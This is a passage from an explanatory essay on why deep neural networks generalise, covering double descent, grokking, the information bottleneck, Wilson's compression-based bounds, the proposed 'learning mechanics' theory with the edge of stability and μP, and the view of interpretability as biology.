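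A small example shows where the peak comes from. Suppose a model multiplies its input by one parameter, and its only training example has input 0.1 and label 1. Only a parameter of 10 fits, so the model predicts 20 for a new input of 2. If each example also has a second input with its own parameter, the model adds the two products. When the second input is 1 in the training example, many pairs of parameters fit. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is about 0.10 and 0.99, which gives a prediction of about 1.2 for a new example with inputs 2 and 1. Zhang and colleagues showed that, for linear models like these, gradient descent starting from zero ends at the fit with the smallest sum of squares.

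Polynomials can behave in the same way. *Deep Double Descent* (2019), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, uses gradient descent to fit a polynomial of degree 1,000. The polynomial passes through every training point and still stays close to the true curve.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found the pattern in modern networks in *Deep Double Descent* (2019). They gave random labels to 15% of the training photographs in CIFAR-10 and trained residual networks of many widths on them. Test error peaked at the width where a network could barely fit the training data. The error also fell, rose and fell again during the training of a single large network. For some translation models, training on 4.5 times as many sentences made the results worse, because the extra sentences moved the peak to models of that size. They thought that a network at the peak has effectively one way to fit its data, so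 every wrong label distorts it, but they called the full mechanism an open question.

Double descent is less common than its fame suggests. In the experiments of *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020), error typically fell steadily as networks grew, and the peak appeared when the researchers added wrong labels. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models, including those by Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams. But Nakkiran and colleagues found peaks on some tasks without adding wrong labels, and one clear case is enough to refute the rule that a perfect fit means a poor model.

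### Learning long after memorising

The runs that Burda and Edwards forgot to stop led to a systematic study of grokking. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in arithmetic tables. One table covered division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. In this arithmetic, 3 divided by 2 is 50, because 2 × 50 is 100, which wraps round to 3. Each number was a separate symbol, so the network could not use the number's digits.

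The network had two layers and about 400,000 parameters, and it trained on half of the roughly 9,300 possible divisions. It got nearly all of these right in fewer than 1,000 steps. On the other half, it improved very little until step 100,000 and approached perfect accuracy only near step 1,000,000. The loss on these unseen divisions had started rising at around step 100. Anyone who followed the usual advice to stop training at that point would have concluded that the network could not learn to divide.

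Such long delays occurred when the network had barely enough training data to learn the rule. With more data, accuracy on seen and unseen problems rose together. When data were that scarce, removing 1% of them in a task about combining permutations lengthened the wait by 40 to 50%. Weight decay, which keeps pulling parameters towards zero, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training.

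In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) traced the delay to the overall size of the parameters. The training loss can be low over a wide range of sizes, but the loss on new data is low only within a narrower range, so a network can fit its training data long before its parameters reach a size at which it generalises. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it in arithmetic, which is stronger evidence for the explanation than fitting the curves alone.

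### The information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem offered a much broader explanation, which was challenged within a year. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tracked how much information each layer's outputs carried about the network's input and about the correct label during training. In their theory, a good layer keeps the information relevant to the label and discards the rest, such as the wallpaper behind a cat in a photo. Tishby called this trade-off the information bottleneck.

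*Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reprints a 2018 version of their abstract, which describes two phases of training. The error falls quickly, and then each layer slowly compresses its information about the input. According to *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021), the researchers averaged their results over 50 networks with random starting values and attributed the networks' ability to generalise to the compression phase.

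*Information Bottleneck* (2021) describes how Andrew Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 with one change. The original networks used tanh, an S-shaped function whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. Saxe's team replaced it with ReLU, which has no upper limit, and the two phases disappeared. They attributed the earlier result to saturation, the flattening of tanh near its limits.

A common way to estimate the information in a layer is to sort its outputs into bins. Suppose the bins are 0.05 wide, and tanh receives 0.2 for one network input and 0.3 for another. It returns 0.197 and 0.291, which fall into different bins. If the parameters then grow tenfold, tanh receives 2 and 3 and returns 0.964 and 0.995, which fall into the same bin. The measured information decreases, although a computer can still tell the two outputs apart. ReLU would return 2 and 3, which fall into different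 bins.

According to *The learning phases in NN* (2022), Saxe and colleagues also concluded that networks can generalise without compression, and that any compression happens during fitting rather than after it. In 2020, a co-author of Tishby's, working with Alexander Alemi, found no compression phase in ensembles of infinitely wide networks. Another group did find compression in networks with added noise, where the outputs for different inputs formed clusters. Compression therefore occurs in some networks, but it cannot be the general reason why networks generalise.

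### Wilson's soft preferences

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalisation, "and it never did". His explanation also relies on compression, but he means the size of the file needed to store a trained network. He adds that he does not think deep learning is fully understood.

He begins by distinguishing a hard inductive bias, which rules some solutions out, as when a statistician allows only straight lines, from a soft one, which allows every solution but favours some over others. In the earlier example, the network y = ax + bx² had the single training point (1, 2). A hard bias towards straight lines would remove the bx² term. A soft bias could penalise b more heavily than a, for example by choosing, among the solutions that fit the data, the one with the smallest value of 10a² + 100b².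 That solution is a = 1.82 and b = 0.18, which gives 4.4 at x = 2, close to the straight line's 4. Gradient descent from zero, without the penalty, gave 6. If a second training point is added at (2, 8), only a = 0 and b = 2 fits both points, so the model adopts the curve despite its larger penalty.

Wilson tested a 15th-degree polynomial with a penalty of this kind, which was larger for higher powers of x. On three problems, it matched or beat both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-degree polynomial at every training set size. This shows that flexibility and restraint need not conflict. In a more surprising example, trained transformers can treat shifted images even more consistently than convolutional networks do, although only convolutional networks have that consistency built in.

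If soft biases explain the puzzles, the puzzles should also appear in simpler models that have such biases, and they do. Wilson's 150th-degree polynomial describes orderly data sensibly but can also fit pure noise. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method, can fit CIFAR-10 perfectly even when some labels have been changed, and its accuracy on new photographs declines gradually as more labels are changed, much as a neural network's does. Wilson traces double descent back to work by Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) notes that double descent also occurs in linear regression. Miller, O'Neill and Bui found grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes (*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, 2023).

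The 2024 paper's title points to one reason the old intuition misled people. Statisticians often studied how well a model predicts at the training inputs when the outputs have fresh noise. A model that has memorised the old noise must do badly on that test. But it can pass through every noisy training point and still be close to the truth almost everywhere else, so it can predict well on new inputs.

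### A limit based on file size

Wilson's formal argument uses a limit on test error that follows from long-standing mathematics:

test error ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + 2 ln K + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

Here K is the compressed size of the trained network in bits, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the allowed chance that the limit fails. Errors are fractions between 0 and 1.

The proof starts with a single function chosen before anyone sees the data. The chance that its test error exceeds its training error by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Training chooses a function after seeing the data, so the limit must hold for all functions at once. Wilson therefore divides the allowed chance of failure, δ, unequally among them. A function that takes K bits to store gets roughly a fraction 2^(−K) of δ, so functions with shorter descriptions get larger shares, and the shares add up to at most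 δ. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to a function's share and solving for t gives the square root. The term 2 ln K accounts for recording how long each description is.

Suppose that n is 1,000,000, K is 100,000 and δ is 0.05. Then K ln 2 is 69,315, while 2 ln K is 23 and ln(1/δ) is 3. Dividing their sum by 2,000,000 gives 0.0347, and the square root is 0.186. A network with a training error of 3% therefore has a test error of at most about 22%, with 95% confidence.

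Without compression, ten million parameters of 32 bits each take 320 million bits, and the same formula gives a useless gap of 10.5. To bring the gap below 1, the file would have to shrink to less than a third of a bit per parameter. The formula does not include the number of parameters itself, so an enormous network that compresses well gets a better guarantee than a small one that does not.

The formula also distinguishes memorising from learning in the experiment of Zhang and colleagues. A random choice among ten classes takes 3.3 bits to record, so a network that has memorised 50,000 such choices needs about 166,000 bits, even with the best compression. The formula then allows a gap of at least 1.07, so it guarantees nothing, as it should for random labels. Real labels follow patterns, so a network that fits them can be compressed to far fewer bits. Wilson argues that compressed size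 is the precise measure of simplicity that Zhang and colleagues said was missing, and he seems to be right on this point.

The guarantees can be fairly tight. Wilson cites Lotfi and colleagues, who guaranteed with at least 95% probability that a network with millions of parameters would have an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. For comparison, the Inception network of Zhang and colleagues got 11 to 14% of new photographs wrong, depending on regularisation. One objection is that such guarantees apply to a compressed copy of the network instead of the one people use. Wilson answers that the copies often perform nearly as well, and that newer guarantees for language models with billions of parameters do not depend on this kind of compression.

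### Why training finds compressible networks

The limit applies once someone has trained a network and found that it compresses well. It does not explain why training produced a compressible network, when experiments had shown that the same network could also memorise random labels, which cannot be compressed.

Wilson's answer is that compressible solutions take up more of the parameter space. Suppose one parameter can lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4 without raising the loss. It can be stored as 0.3, which takes one digit. A parameter that must lie within 0.00001 of some value needs about five digits, and a random search is 10,000 times less likely to land in its range than in the first one. With many parameters these ratios multiply, so regions where the loss is flat take up vastly more volume than sharp ones. Adding parameters enlarges the flat regions further. This would explain why larger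 networks can take less memory to store after training than smaller ones, a finding Wilson stresses.

Many researchers instead attribute generalisation to the randomness that small batches bring to gradient descent. Wilson cites two results against this. Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained large residual networks using all the data at every step, and the networks performed nearly as well as those trained with small batches. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues drew parameters at random, without gradient descent, until they found a network with a low loss. It generalised about as well as trained networks.

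The guessing experiment can work only on tiny problems. A random network that does no better than a coin toss at telling two kinds of image apart will label 30 images correctly about once in a billion tries. Nobody could repeat this with 50,000 photographs, so the experiment does not show how much gradient descent contributes on problems of realistic size.

Flatness is also an imperfect guide, as Wilson acknowledges. The network y = w₂w₁x doubles its input when w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, and also when w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.2, but the loss curves 100 times as sharply along w₂ in the second case. Small parameters are no better as a general measure. When Zhang and colleagues improved the inputs to a model that recognised digits, its error halved, although the norm (overall length) of its parameters rose from about 220 to 390.

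Grokking is a harder case for Wilson, because a rule that is simple for a person to write down is evidently not always simple for a network to find. The transformers that Power and colleagues trained did not learn the short rule x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 within 100,000 steps, even when given 95% of the table. They memorised the entries they were given. Longer training might have changed this, but the networks did learn a rule that looks more complicated to a person, which was to divide if y was odd and subtract if it was even.

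*Solomonoff induction* (2026) raises a more general problem with explanations of this kind. The title refers to an ideal learner that considers every possible program and gives exponentially more weight to shorter ones. Wilson uses this learner as a model. The paper criticises a similar argument made by Mingard and colleagues in 2025. It notes that any method of prediction amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language, since a language could have a one-word name for a memorised table. Finding that networks favour simple functions therefore doesn't explain why the kind of simplicity they favour suits photographs and sentences.

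Wilson's partial reply is that translating between programming languages takes a program of at most some kilobytes, which he considers negligible beside terabytes of data. But the network in the worked example occupied only 12.5 kilobytes, so a 10-kilobyte translator would raise its gap from 0.19 to 0.25. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 examples, the translator alone would produce a gap of 0.74. The choice of language therefore matters a great deal for the small datasets on which researchers discovered the puzzles, though little for the largest ones.

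Simon and colleagues accept that networks may be biased towards simple functions, and cite Wilson among others for the idea. They still want to know how architecture and training produce the bias, and expect that only a close study of the training process will reveal this. Wilson himself calls the stronger compression bias of larger models "a fascinating open question" and says researchers are at an early stage of understanding how scale affects this bias.

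### What Wilson still finds distinctive

Wilson lists three ways in which neural networks do differ from most other models. One is that they learn their own features. A polynomial always combines the same features (x, x², x³ and so on), and training adjusts only the weight given to each. Training a neural network also changes the features themselves. Two photographs of faces turned to the same angle may share hardly any pixels, but a network trained to estimate the angle can learn to represent them similarly. It can then estimate an angle of 60 degrees after training only on angles far from it. Other methods can also learn features, but neural networks do it efficiently when the inputs contain thousands of numbers, and Wilson says it is not entirely clear why.

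He also points to mode connectivity. Researchers can usually connect the solutions from two separate training runs by a simple path along which the training loss stays close to zero, even though networks along the path make different predictions on new data. They used to picture these solutions as isolated valleys.

The third is the range of tasks a single network can do. A language model trained only to continue text can forecast a series of measurements about as well as models built for that purpose, without any change to its parameters. Wilson calls this breadth unprecedented. He suggests it arises because networks and real data share a bias towards short descriptions.

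His limit on test error does little to explain this breadth, because in its basic form it assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training data. It covers new photographs of the same ten classes, but not cows on a beach after training on cows on grass, or Barak's example of a model that can use in French the mathematics it learned in English. Windows on Theory's *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* similarly argues that thinking of deep learning purely as statistics "misses crucial aspects of its success". The abilities that most surprise researchers in language models are largely of this kind, and Wilson himself says they are not well understood.

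## The view that a mathematical theory of training is emerging

Wilson's limit on test error does not explain how training arrives at a network that compresses well. In April 2026, a group of fourteen led by Jamie Simon and Daniel Kunin argued that researchers are beginning to answer such questions with a theory of the training process. The group calls this theory learning mechanics, after the branch of physics that explains how forces move objects.

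### What they mean by a mechanics

Simon and colleagues want equations that describe how a network's parameters change during training, in terms of aggregate quantities such as the loss or how sharply it curves. The slopes of the loss move the network through the space of its possible parameter values until the loss stops falling, much as forces in physics move an object through space until it settles.

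They also want a different kind of answer from the one statisticians usually give. In the worked example, Wilson's formula guaranteed a test error of at most about 22%. A mechanics would predict the actual error in a typical run, and anyone could check the prediction by training the network.

Simon and colleagues say a theory of training should be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. "Fundamental" means that any assumption about trained networks must eventually follow from the rules of training. "Humble" means that researchers should state where the theory fails, and Simon and colleagues expect it to fail for many small or hand-built networks.

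The title of their paper is a forecast. They concede that theory now plays little part in daily practice, call current understanding "primitive", and describe work on large models as still "more alchemy than science". They support this forecast with five kinds of evidence, each with a precedent in physics.

| Evidence | Example in deep learning | Precedent in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified networks with exact solutions | Networks without the fixed function between layers | The hydrogen atom |
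| Limits that remove detail | Infinitely wide networks | A gas with infinitely many particles |
| Simple laws found by measurement | Scaling laws, the edge of stability | Boyle's law, Ohm's law |
| Hyperparameters that can be separated from one another | Rules for changing the learning rate with width | The Reynolds number, which predicts turbulence |
| Behaviour common to very different systems | Similar representations in different networks | Magnets and fluids near a critical point |

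### A network with an exact solution

A deep linear network has several layers but no nonlinear function between them. It can compute nothing that a single layer can't, but its training is complicated because its output depends on the product of the layers' weights.

The smallest case is y = w₂w₁x. Suppose the data call for the product u = w₂w₁ to equal some target s. If both parameters start at the same small value and the learning rate is tiny, u changes over time t according to

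du/dt = 2u(s − u)

At first u grows slowly because it is small, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches its target s. Starting from 0.001, u gets halfway to a target of 4 at time 1.04, but halfway to a target of 1 only at time 3.45. At time 1.5, a network learning both targets in separate parts would have learned 98% of the strong pattern (target 4) and 2% of the weak one (target 1).

In 2014 Andrew Saxe and two co-authors showed that larger deep linear networks split into independent pieces like these, given suitable inputs and starting values. Such networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first. They are too limited to learn to recognise a cat, but ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. If weak patterns are mostly noise, a network that has not yet learned them will generalise better than one that has. This may be one source of the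 soft preference for simplicity that Wilson describes.

### Two kinds of infinite width

Another way to simplify a network is to let the number of neurons in each layer grow without limit, so that only their average behaviour matters. The result depends on how the network scales down its output as it widens.

Suppose a network adds up the signals of 10,000 neurons and training has to change the output by 1. Each signal has to shift by only 0.01 if the network divides the sum by 100, the square root of its width, but by 1 if it divides by 10,000. As the width grows, the shift in the first case shrinks towards zero, so the network learns its task while its features barely change. Researchers call this the lazy regime and the second case the rich regime.

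Lazy networks are easy to analyze mathematically because their training amounts to linear regression on fixed features. Theorists can predict their test error accurately, and they also reproduce double descent. But they cannot learn new features, an ability Wilson lists among the distinctive strengths of neural networks, and theories based on them often overestimate how much data a real network needs.

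Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment that shows both regimes in one finite network. They trained a network of 200 neurons to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its parameters grew and clustered around the directions of the smaller network's three neurons. When they multiplied the output by 30, the parameters hardly moved but the loss still fell, so a falling loss does not prove that a network is learning features.

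Much of this work assumes that a real network is a rough approximation to an infinite one, as a weather forecast on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. The group calls this the Discretization Hypothesis and admits that nobody has made it precise or proved it. They say it would be refuted if finite size turned out to have a general benefit that researchers could not obtain in any other way.

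### The edge of stability

The best of the measured laws concerns the learning rate. For a single parameter x with the loss λx²/2, the slope is λx, and λ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

new x = x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

After t steps, x is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times its starting value. x shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which requires λ to be less than 2/η. If λ is larger, every step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. With a learning rate η of 0.01, the limit on λ is 200.

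| Curvature λ | Multiplier at each step | x after 50 steps, starting at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 190 | −0.9 | 0.005 |
| 200 | −1 | 1 |
| 210 | −1.1 | 117 |

This is why the one-parameter network y = wx, whose loss has curvature 2, never settled at a learning rate of 1.

A large network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions, and the largest of these curvatures is its sharpness. A standard calculation suggests that training will diverge if the sharpness exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness of real networks trained on all their data at every step. The sharpness rose until it reached 2/η, and training then became unstable but did not diverge. The sharpness stayed at or just above 2/η, and the loss fluctuated over short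 periods but fell over long ones.

When the researchers lowered the learning rate partway through, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new, higher limit. Cutting the rate from 0.01 to 0.005, for example, raises the limit from 200 to 400. The pattern held for three architectures trained on CIFAR-10 photographs at various learning rates. The learning rate therefore affects both how fast a network reaches a solution and which solutions it can reach.

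Adding a second parameter shows what holds the sharpness in place. Suppose training also adjusts λ, and the loss is λx²/2 − 8λ. The second term lowers the loss as λ grows, and stands in for whatever makes real networks sharpen. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step changes λ by 0.01 × (8 − x²/2). While x is near zero, λ rises by about 0.08 a step. Once λ passes 200, x swings from side to side, further each time. When the swings exceed 4, x²/2 is greater than 8 and λ begins to fall. Once λ is below 200, the swings shrink, which lets λ rise again. Starting from x = 1 and λ = 200, λ stays within about five of the limit for the first few hundred steps.

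Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee worked out a general version of this mechanism in 2022. The swings that a steep direction causes push the network towards places where that direction is less steep. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022), Zhu, Wang and colleagues constructed a simple function with the same behaviour and proved, for a large region of starting points, why its final sharpness is close to 2/η. In 2025 Jeremy Cohen, who also co-wrote the April paper, and his colleagues averaged out the swings, leaving the smooth path that training would take if the loss included a penalty on curvature. Their equations closely matched the training of realistic networks under several optimisers, the procedures that turn slopes into parameter changes.

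This comes close to what the group wants from a theory. Researchers measured a regularity, others derived it, and the derivation's predictions matched new training runs. But the averaging covers training on all the data at once, while developers of large models use batches. Nobody has explained quantitatively why realistic networks sharpen, or knows why limiting sharpness sometimes improves generalisation. An answer to the second question would be this work's most useful contribution to Wilson's argument about flat solutions.

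### Carrying a learning rate from a small network to a large one

Learning rates have to change with the size of the network. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with a tenth of the rate it used for the smallest model in the series. Trying several rates on the largest model would mean paying for several of the most expensive training runs.

A neuron that adds up n inputs shows why a network's width affects the learning rate it needs. At the start, the neuron's parameters are random, so their contributions partly cancel and the sum grows only with the square root of n. Training instead pushes every parameter in the direction that reduces the loss, so the changes add up and their total grows in proportion to n. Adam moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step. If the inputs are about 1 in size and the rate is 0.001, one step changes the sum by about 0.26 in a layer 256 neurons wide, but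 by about 8.2 in a layer 8,192 wide. A rate that suits the narrow network is therefore too high for the wide one. Dividing the rate by 32, the ratio of the widths, brings the change back to about 0.26.

Greg Yang and Edward Hu turned this kind of reasoning into a general system in 2021. They wrote the learning rate as

η = η₀ × widthᶜ

and chose the exponent c separately for each kind of layer. With Adam, c is −1 for most of the parameters. They showed that every choice of exponents that neither blows up nor leaves the network unable to learn gives either lazy or rich training in the limit of infinite width. The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, is the choice under which features keep changing at any width. The number η₀ no longer depends on width, so developers can find it by trial on a small network and use it on a large one.

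In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) measured how much compute this saves. They tuned a model with 13 million parameters and used its settings to train one the size of BERT-large, a Google language model with 350 million. The larger model beat the published results for BERT-large, and the whole search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. They also beat the published results for the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 using settings from a 40-million-parameter model, with a search that took 7% as much compute as the main training run. They also trained transformers of several widths on Wikipedia text. The best learning rate fell as width increased under the usual rules but stayed nearly constant under μP.

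The theory does not fully explain this success. It predicts that the best η₀ approaches a fixed value as the width goes to infinity, but not how quickly. In practice, the best value settles at a small enough width for small networks to be useful guides to larger ones. Simon and colleagues cite work suggesting that a few statistics of the network stabilise quickly and largely determine the best settings, which would partly explain why. The theory of depth is less settled. Dividing each layer's contribution by the depth leads transformers to different solutions than dividing it by the square root of the depth, and it is not yet clear which of the two limits matters more.

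People disagree about how much this theory has helped developers. When Imbue, an AI company where Simon works, announced the paper by Simon and colleagues, it said that μP is now used in production-scale training of language models. Imbue also paid for the retreat where the project began, so it has an interest in the answer. *Quick Paper Review*, a critical post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two discussion sites popular with AI safety researchers, calls μP the notable exception in a field that has "yielded little practical fruit". But the reviewer adds that people could find the same rules by experiment or from a toy model.

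μP, a rule for adjusting a network's learning rates as it gets wider, arguably counts as a success for theory, even if a short argument about a neuron's inputs can now roughly reproduce it. Physicists also simplify their derivations after the fact. OpenAI had already found by experience that wider models need lower learning rates, but it had not found the exact rule. GPT-3's largest model was 16 times as wide as its smallest and used a rate ten times lower, while μP would have made the rate 16 times lower for most of the weights.

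### Different networks that end up alike

The remaining evidence is that networks with different designs often learn similar things. When researchers gave the same random noise to image generators with different architectures, the generators produced nearly identical pictures. As language models improve, their internal representations also become more like those of vision models, which learn from photographs rather than text. These results suggest that what a network learns does not depend entirely on its architecture, so a theory would not have to start again with each new design.

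How alike the networks are depends on how researchers measure it. Two networks may place the same photographs closest together and still arrange the full set very differently. Simon and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Fabian Gröger and co-authors in which the apparent convergence depended crucially on the chosen measure, and they list the choice of measure among their open questions. The convergence is therefore weaker evidence than the edge of stability, where researchers know what to measure and the predicted number is exact.

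### Predicting a scaling exponent in advance

Kaplan's team found that loss falls as a power law in model size, with an exponent of 0.076. Several theories can explain why the curve should be a power law, but predicting its exponent before training is much harder.

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed that the exponent reflects the dimension of the data, d, which is the number of independent ways the data can vary. A photograph may contain thousands of numbers but vary in far fewer ways, such as the position of an object or the direction of the light. A model with N parameters can divide this d-dimensional space into about N cells, each about N^(−1/d) across. If the model fits a linear function in each cell, its error is proportional to the square of the cell's width, and its squared error to the fourth power, or N^(−4/d). An exponent of 0.076 would then mean that d is about 53.

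Eric Michaud, another of the fourteen, and his colleagues suggested in 2023 that a model acquires many separate skills, starting with the most useful. If the kth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+α), and a model with N parameters has room for a number of skills proportional to N, then the loss from the skills it lacks is roughly proportional to N^(−α). The exponent here comes from how quickly skills become rare. On this theory, each skill could appear suddenly while the total loss falls smoothly, which would reconcile scaling laws with abrupt new abilities.

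Both theories contain a number that researchers can adjust until the curve fits, so a good fit is little evidence for either. A serious test would be to measure d, or the frequencies of skills, from the data alone and publish the predicted exponent before training the models. According to Simon and colleagues, no existing theory can make such a prediction robustly in realistic settings. The exponent may also depend on the architecture and the optimiser. Simon and colleagues see progress in a February 2026 paper by Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues, which aims to derive scaling laws from the statistics of natural language.

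It is also unclear which exponent a theory should predict. Kaplan's formula has no floor, while the formula from Hoffmann's team subtracts a floor of 1.69 and gives an exponent of 0.34 for model size. Under Sharma and Kaplan's formula, that exponent would imply a dimension of about 12 instead of 53. Estimates of the floor are uncertain, so theorists might predict the right exponent and have trouble showing that it is right.

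### Why Adam and Muon beat simpler methods

Developers train large language models with optimisers that adjust the slopes before using them to change the parameters. With Adam, a parameter whose slope is usually 100 moves about as far as one whose slope is usually 0.01, whereas plain gradient descent would move the first 10,000 times as far as the second. Muon, introduced in 2024, does something similar for a whole matrix of parameters. It separates the proposed change into independent directions and makes them equally strong, so that strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 all become 1.

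Adam and Muon probably work well partly because they keep moving along the flat floor of a valley in the loss, where plain gradient descent moves slowly. But Adam treats each parameter separately, so it helps most when the steep and flat directions line up with individual parameters. In a valley that runs diagonally between two parameters, both slopes are about the same size, and dividing each by its own size changes little. A full explanation would have to show why Adam's correction, or Muon's, works so well on the losses that language models produce.

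Simon and colleagues call the reasons for the success of some optimisers "fundamentally unclear", but they also list Muon among the practical benefits of theory. Both can be true, because a theoretical idea can suggest a design without explaining why it works better, but the second claim is weaker than it seems. To pass a real test, a theory would have to predict how many fewer steps Adam or Muon would need than plain gradient descent on a network nobody had trained, and when that advantage would disappear.

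The group lists ten open problems that it expects a theory to solve within the next decade, including the optimiser question and the scaling exponents. Others are to find a solvable model of a network that is both deep and genuinely non-linear, and to define a precise measure of the simplicity that training favours. If the main problems are still open in 2036, the group's forecast will look much weaker.

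### Four doubts about the programme

Competent people have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that the successful systems are recent, that researchers can now test ideas with quick experiments, that physicists and neuroscientists have joined the search, and that major sciences usually take several decades to develop. The point about experiments is convincing, since Cohen's team could not have found the edge of stability by proving theorems about idealised networks. The comparison with other sciences is much weaker, because the same could be said of almost any field without results.

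A second doubt is that the networks theorists understand are nothing like a large language model. The group agrees that a theory of language models will take a long time, and offers "local theories" of parts of the training process in the meantime. Its examples are scaling laws, μP, optimisers, and ways to trace a model's output to the training examples that influenced it. Scaling laws shouldn't be on that list, since researchers found them by measurement and still cannot explain them. μP does belong there, and it supports the claim that a theory of one part can help with a model that nobody understands as a whole, but it is not evidence that such theories will eventually combine into a theory of language models.

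Other sceptics think the field needs a theory of data, because the data determine what a network can learn. Simon and colleagues answer that it needs theories of both data and training. This seems right, but it makes their task much bigger. A theory of training that ignored the data would make the same predictions for the real and random labels in the experiment by Zhang's team. Yet most solvable models use artificial data, such as random numbers drawn from a bell curve.

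A commenter under *Quick Paper Review* takes this objection further, arguing that sophisticated theories of training have explained so little about the leading models that the important complexity must lie in the data. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, the commenter says, but nobody knows how to derive that from the three loss functions. The reviewer replies that data cannot be the whole explanation, because a rock learns nothing from any amount of it, and asks why a theory of data should turn out to be more useful than the theories of training have been. The rock example is a good answer to anyone who wants to ignore the learner, but it does not help the group explain why some tasks are more alike than others.

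A final objection is that AI systems might work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs will probably come from people working with AI, and that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can read. The reviewer finds this their weakest reply, mainly because of doubts that the present work is useful. The prediction about people working with AI also looks less certain than it did in April, since AI systems have now solved every problem in FrontierMath's hardest tier. But those problems were precisely stated, whereas much of the work in a science of training is deciding what to measure. Cohen's team, for example, had to think of plotting sharpness against 2/η. The argument about oversight would hold even if AI did most of the work, provided that the theory covered what overseers need to know.

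### Whether the ambition is too low

*Quick Paper Review* calls the paper more of a manifesto than a neutral assessment. The reviewer thinks its case that some theory will emerge is stronger than its case that the theory will be broad or useful. According to the review, researchers in this field have so far mostly explained facts that others had already discovered. Even a complete learning mechanics would not identify the procedure a particular network uses, so it would not help someone audit that network.

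The last point is correct, but it is an objection to the title more than to the research. Explaining why training works would answer the question of method, and predicting exponents would answer part of the question of prediction. Simon and colleagues leave most of the question of mechanism to interpretability, which they compare to biology and their own work to physics. The complaint about explaining old facts applies to the edge of stability, which Cohen's team observed a year before Damian's team explained it, but not to μP, which gave developers learning rates for networks they had not yet trained.

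In a discussion under another post, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, the same reviewer wrote that learning mechanics seems to have "dropped the level of ambition so much as to be uninteresting". A commenter compared the field to physics before the Second World War, when no single tool could explain whether the sun would explode, yet physicists were on the right track. The reviewer replied that those physicists already knew what the sun was made of and where its energy came from. In the reviewer's view, deep learning researchers have scaling laws, which resemble the known relations between a star's mass and its brightness, but only a very rudimentary idea of what produces a capable network.

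I find the reviewer's version of the comparison more accurate, but it is not a reason to give up on theory. The reviewer wants much more theoretical research and asks only that any broad theory offer either a clearly new insight or surprising experimental results. After further reading and discussion with the commenter, the reviewer became slightly more positive about deep learning theory, particularly the work on wide networks whose features change.

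Work has continued steadily since April, but without a decisive success on the scaling exponents or the optimiser question. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026), from June, applies the mathematics of systems whose behaviour changes abruptly when a setting passes a threshold. In the same month, Stella Biderman and colleagues argued in a position paper that a science of AI must study how models change during training. This supports the aims of Simon's group but does not test its predictions. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reviews the field using ideas from physics, including phase transitions and energy landscapes, an approach Simon and colleagues favour.

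*From Approximation to Emergence*, a book-length treatment from July, is more cautious about combining the pieces. It lists each theory's assumptions and the phenomena that the theory leaves out. For example, a theorem about lazy networks may explain why very wide networks reach a low loss but not how they learn features.

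## The view that trained models must be studied like organisms

Even a complete theory of training would not show what procedure a particular network uses to add two numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such procedures in trained networks. Josh Batson, who does this work at Anthropic, told MIT Technology Review that it is "very much a biological type of analysis" and "not like math or physics", as Futurism reported in January 2026.

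### Grown rather than built

Amodei compares the way developers choose a network's architecture, data and training algorithm with the way a gardener chooses a plant's species, waters it and gives it a trellis. This care determines roughly where the plant will grow but not its exact shape. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compare training with evolution, as Hinton did.

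If the comparison with organisms holds, nobody can work out a network's mechanisms from the training algorithm alone, just as nobody could deduce the circulation of the blood from natural selection. William Harvey investigated circulation in 1628 by tying a band around an arm and watching the veins swell below it, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory. If Lillicrap and Kording are right that no compact account of a capable network exists, researchers could still describe one at length, as an anatomy textbook describes the body.

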